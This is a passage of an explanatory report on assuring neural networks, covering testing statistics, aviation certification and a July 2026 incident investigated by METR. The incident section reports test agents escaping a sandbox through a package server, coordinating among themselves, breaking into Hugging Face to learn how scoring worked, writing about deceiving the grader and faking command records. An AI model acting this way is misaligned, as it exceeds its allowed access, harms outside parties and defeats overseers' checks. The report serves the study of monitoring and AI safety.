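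A larger fleet of 2,500 cars would drive the 275 million miles in six months. But if the company installed a new network every month, each version would drive about 46 million miles, and even with no deaths over that distance, the true rate could be as high as 6.5 deaths per 100 million miles. The company could add the versions' miles together only by assuming that no update made the cars more dangerous, which is part of what it wants to show. Most updates probably change little, so the older miles are still some evidence, but the formula gives no way to calculate how much.

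The trials must also resemble later use. Driving a million miles on dry roads provides little evidence about driving in snow, just as KataGo's millions of games provided little evidence about how it would play against opponents who surround a ring of stones.

Random trials also tend to miss rare failures, as Pasareanu points out in *SafeDNN*, a NASA talk. Pasareanu's team instead calculates the share of a network's possible inputs that lead to failure. For example, if the two inputs to the distance network from the start of the report are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and any output above 0.99 counts as a failure, the failing inputs form two small triangles with a total area of 0.0001. The failure rate is therefore exactly 1 in 10,000, and a test on 1,000 random inputs would find no failure about 90% of the time. For the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, the calculation found a real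 chance of a wrong instruction in some cases that sampling missed. However, the calculation needs a reliable description of how often each input occurs, and the number of regions to measure grows quickly with the size of the network.

### How aviation regulators approach networks

In aviation, counting failures is impractical as the only evidence of safety. Regulators generally expect the chance that an airliner's system fails catastrophically to be below one in a billion per flight hour. Demonstrating this by counting would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years with a thousand aircraft constantly in the air. Regulators therefore also examine how engineers developed the system. For ordinary software, engineers write down requirements, link each part of the code to a requirement and test the code against it, but they cannot link a neural network's individual weights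 to requirements in this way.

Formal verification might fill part of this gap, and Ladner and colleagues call formal guarantees essential for certification. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, studied the idea with Collins Aerospace in *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (2023). They examined a deep network that estimates how much longer mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so a wrong estimate does not directly affect an aircraft's controls in flight.

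EASA and Collins used formal methods, together with statistical ones, to check three things about the network:

- its stability,
- its robustness, and
- whether it behaves as intended.

For a network of this kind, stability could mean that a small change in a vibration reading changes the estimate only slightly, and intended behaviour could mean that stronger vibration never lengthens the estimated life. As with stop signs, these properties do not guarantee accuracy, since a network that always estimated 500 hours would satisfy both.

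The study concluded that the tools still needed to scale better and apply more widely, especially for networks with many inputs. It did not recommend any particular tool. Slides by Cofer (2023) list "positioning Collins as a tech leader in the area" among the project's goals, so Collins had a commercial reason to present the results favourably. But the study chose a modest component and openly admitted the problem of scale, so it probably did not greatly overstate what the methods could do.

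A follow-up project with Airbus Protect and two other organisations looked at harder cases. EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome* lists them as transcribing air traffic control conversations, avoiding collisions between drones with ACAS Xu, and using cameras to inspect aircraft for maintenance. The project examined whether training data represent real conditions, whether a network's performance carries over to new data, and how robust the network and its training are.

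It also worked out a practical version of EASA's "W-shaped" development process. Engineers first check the requirements, the data and the trained network. They check the network again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer, because conversion can change how the network behaves.

The second issue of EASA's AI concept paper gives guidance for networks that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA said the follow-up project's results would support its rulemaking on AI and its work with EUROCAE, a European standards body. EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE have been developing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. They designed the first version for networks that engineers train before installation and then leave unchanged. This restriction avoids the problem of monthly updates, but a company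 that improves its network must show again that the network is safe.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has sponsored research on a more general approach. Paul, Prince and colleagues at GE tried it on a system that uses AI to help align an aircraft with a runway. The approach replaces a long list of required activities with three "overarching properties":

| Property | What the developer must show | Difficulty for a network |
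|---|---|---|
| Intent | The written requirements describe what people want | Someone must define "runway" for a camera image |
| Correctness | The system meets the requirements in all foreseeable conditions | Verifiers struggle with large networks and images |
| Innocuity | Anything in the system that the requirements do not call for is harmless | Nobody can list what else the network has learned |

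An engineer can delete unnecessary code from a program or explain why it is harmless. In a network, it can be hard to prove that even a single unit is unnecessary, as the 3-SAT example showed. The approach lets a developer choose what evidence to present but doesn't make that evidence easier to produce. NASA (2024) identified the kinds of evidence a learned component in an aircraft would need, and described its suggestions for using that evidence as preliminary.

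Regulators' work on networks has therefore consisted mainly of guidance, research and trial cases. No regulator appears to have approved a deep network for a function whose failure could crash an airliner.

### An incident with general-purpose agents

Unlike a bearing estimator, which has one task and a fixed set of inputs, a general-purpose agent can run almost any command on a computer, and its developer doesn't have to certify it as an aircraft manufacturer would. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Agents reached the internet through a server that was supposed to supply them only with software packages, and some of them then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

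METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through the package server and about 700 of those had joined the attack.

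The transcripts suggest a motive that would have been hard to guess from the agents' actions. Many of the test's tasks were impossible, so the agents looked for a way to get the scoring program to pass them anyway. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed the program would also check whether they had found them in the permitted way, which OpenAI's version of the test did not do. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, and they often wrote openly about deceiving the scoring program.

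In its own technical report, OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find or steal solutions. So the two investigations emphasized different motives, even though both had access to the agents' reasoning.

The test had relied on several assumptions that nobody had established beforehand:

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Agents cannot reach the internet | They got out through unknown flaws in the package server |
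| Agents work separately | About 1,200 exchanged messages |
| Agents can solve the tasks as intended | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed in the messages were among these |
| Staff will stop a dangerous test | On June 27, staff traced an alert to the test and to the agents' messages, but advised that the test did not need to stop |

The first assumption is about ordinary software, so the opacity of networks was not the only cause of the incident. On July 5, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken control of the package server. They took it offline, blocked the routes they knew about and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7. By the next day, agents had found another way to exchange messages, so these fixes, like the defences of KataGo, had addressed only the known attack.

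The second assumption also matters for the statistics, because the 3/n rule requires independent trials. Of the 533 agents METR looked at that had been reading the messages for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined the attack. A thousand agents that can influence each other may therefore count as far fewer than a thousand independent trials, perhaps close to one.

An agent's failure rate can also change with its conditions. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into systems outside their task could fall more than 100-fold when they received the instructions and tools that OpenAI uses in its products. For example, a model that attempts this in one out of 10,000 runs in a product might attempt it in one out of 100 runs in a research test, so a clean record with customers would be weak evidence of how the model would behave in the test.

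### Limits of the investigation

METR's investigators could not read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of words or word fragments. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and used about $400,000 worth of computing on the analysis. They found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

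Agents testing ways to fool the scoring program had created false records of commands in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases that METR found were small and obvious, but more skilful tampering would have been harder to notice. The investigators had no access to the research model behind about 95% of the agents. The agreed scope did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

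On the forum LessWrong, readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that OpenAI had set the scope and could remove passages. One wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as US transport accident investigators. METR was not paid, though it had free use of OpenAI's models, and it states that it disclosed any redaction that removed something important to its conclusions. But it acknowledges that it made some decisions about the text partly because it was worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders. This is a good reason to be cautious about the report's tone, though its main findings are unflattering to OpenAI.

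### Safety cases, staged release and monitoring

OpenAI now wants developers to write safety cases before they continue training their most capable models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) defines these as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". A very simple one for the July test might have read:

The claim that agents in this test cannot reach the internet rests on two reasons. Their only outside connection is to the package server, and that server passes on only requests for approved packages. As evidence for the second reason, staff sent the server other requests, and it refused them all.

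The second reason turned out to be false. Writing the argument down might have alerted reviewers that everything depended on one server, but it would not have revealed the server's unknown flaws. A safety case can include proofs, but it usually also relies on tests and expert judgement. OpenAI calls such cases an aspiration and says it will be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

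OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safeguards for three stages. Researchers first keep a new model in a sandbox. OpenAI's staff may then use it while the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely. Customers receive it last, with protection against misuse. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves to the next stage.

Staged release can reveal common failures before they affect many people, but it is much less useful for finding rare ones. Suppose 1,000 employees each give a model ten tasks a day for a week, without a serious failure. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 23,000. If customers then gave the model 100 million tasks a day, there could be more than 4,000 serious failures daily.

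Monitoring continues after release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools. The monitors are AI models that read other models' actions and written reasoning. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the new safeguards increase the computing needed for some parts of training by about 20% on average.

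OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the test used a known incident, and OpenAI acknowledges that it improved its searches for such behaviour with hindsight. The test does not show how often the monitors would miss a new kind of failure, or whether they would raise so many false alarms that staff ignored them. Monitors also depend on what the agents write, and written reasoning can leave out the real reason for an action.

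Sandboxes and monitors, like shields, limit what a network can do without explaining how it works. Unlike the simple car shield, they have to work without a complete list of what an agent's commands might lead to. OpenAI's report therefore recommends several independent safeguards, and argues that establishing a security guarantee once is not enough, because later changes to the system may break it. OpenAI plans to use its own models to look continually for such breaks.

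### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as having "systemic risk". Providers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods and document attempts to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act does not require providers to explain how a model's weights produce its outputs, or to prove any property of the model. Providers may use interpretability research in their evaluations, but can also rely on behavioural tests.

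The Act comes closer to requiring interpretability for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess whether people can repay a loan. These must be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret and properly use their output. People affected by certain decisions can also ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank could probably give this explanation without understanding its network as a whole, since it concerns only one decision. For aircraft, the Act mostly leaves the details to aviation law, and therefore to EASA.

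It is less clear whether these rules cover research models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company follows the Act and a Californian law on advanced AI. It applies the required risk assessments to models OpenAI has released, but covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets round human oversight. The model behind most of the July attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so evaluations required only before a release would not have caught the problem.

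### What incident records cannot show

Incident records are seldom enough to estimate how often failures occur, because companies do not usually publish the number of runs. Ten known break-ins would be alarming in a thousand runs but much less so in a billion. The number of failures is also uncertain. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in. A similar failure that harmed no outsider might never become public.

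The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Better logs would make it possible to compare models and spot trends, provided companies also recorded how many runs they monitored.

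The July records also cannot show whether a readable policy would have prevented the attack, because nobody has built one that can do the same work to compare the agents with. If one existed, an engineer might have found a rule such as "if the task seems impossible, look for a way round the restrictions" and removed it before the test. OpenAI later reviewed training records and found that one of the training runs behind the main model had increasingly rewarded such behaviour.

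But people could already read much of the agents' reasoning in July, and their monitoring did not catch it in time. The staff who investigated the June alert knew that agents were using the package server to exchange messages. A rule that such a discovery always stops the test might have made more difference to that decision than a clearer view of the neural network.
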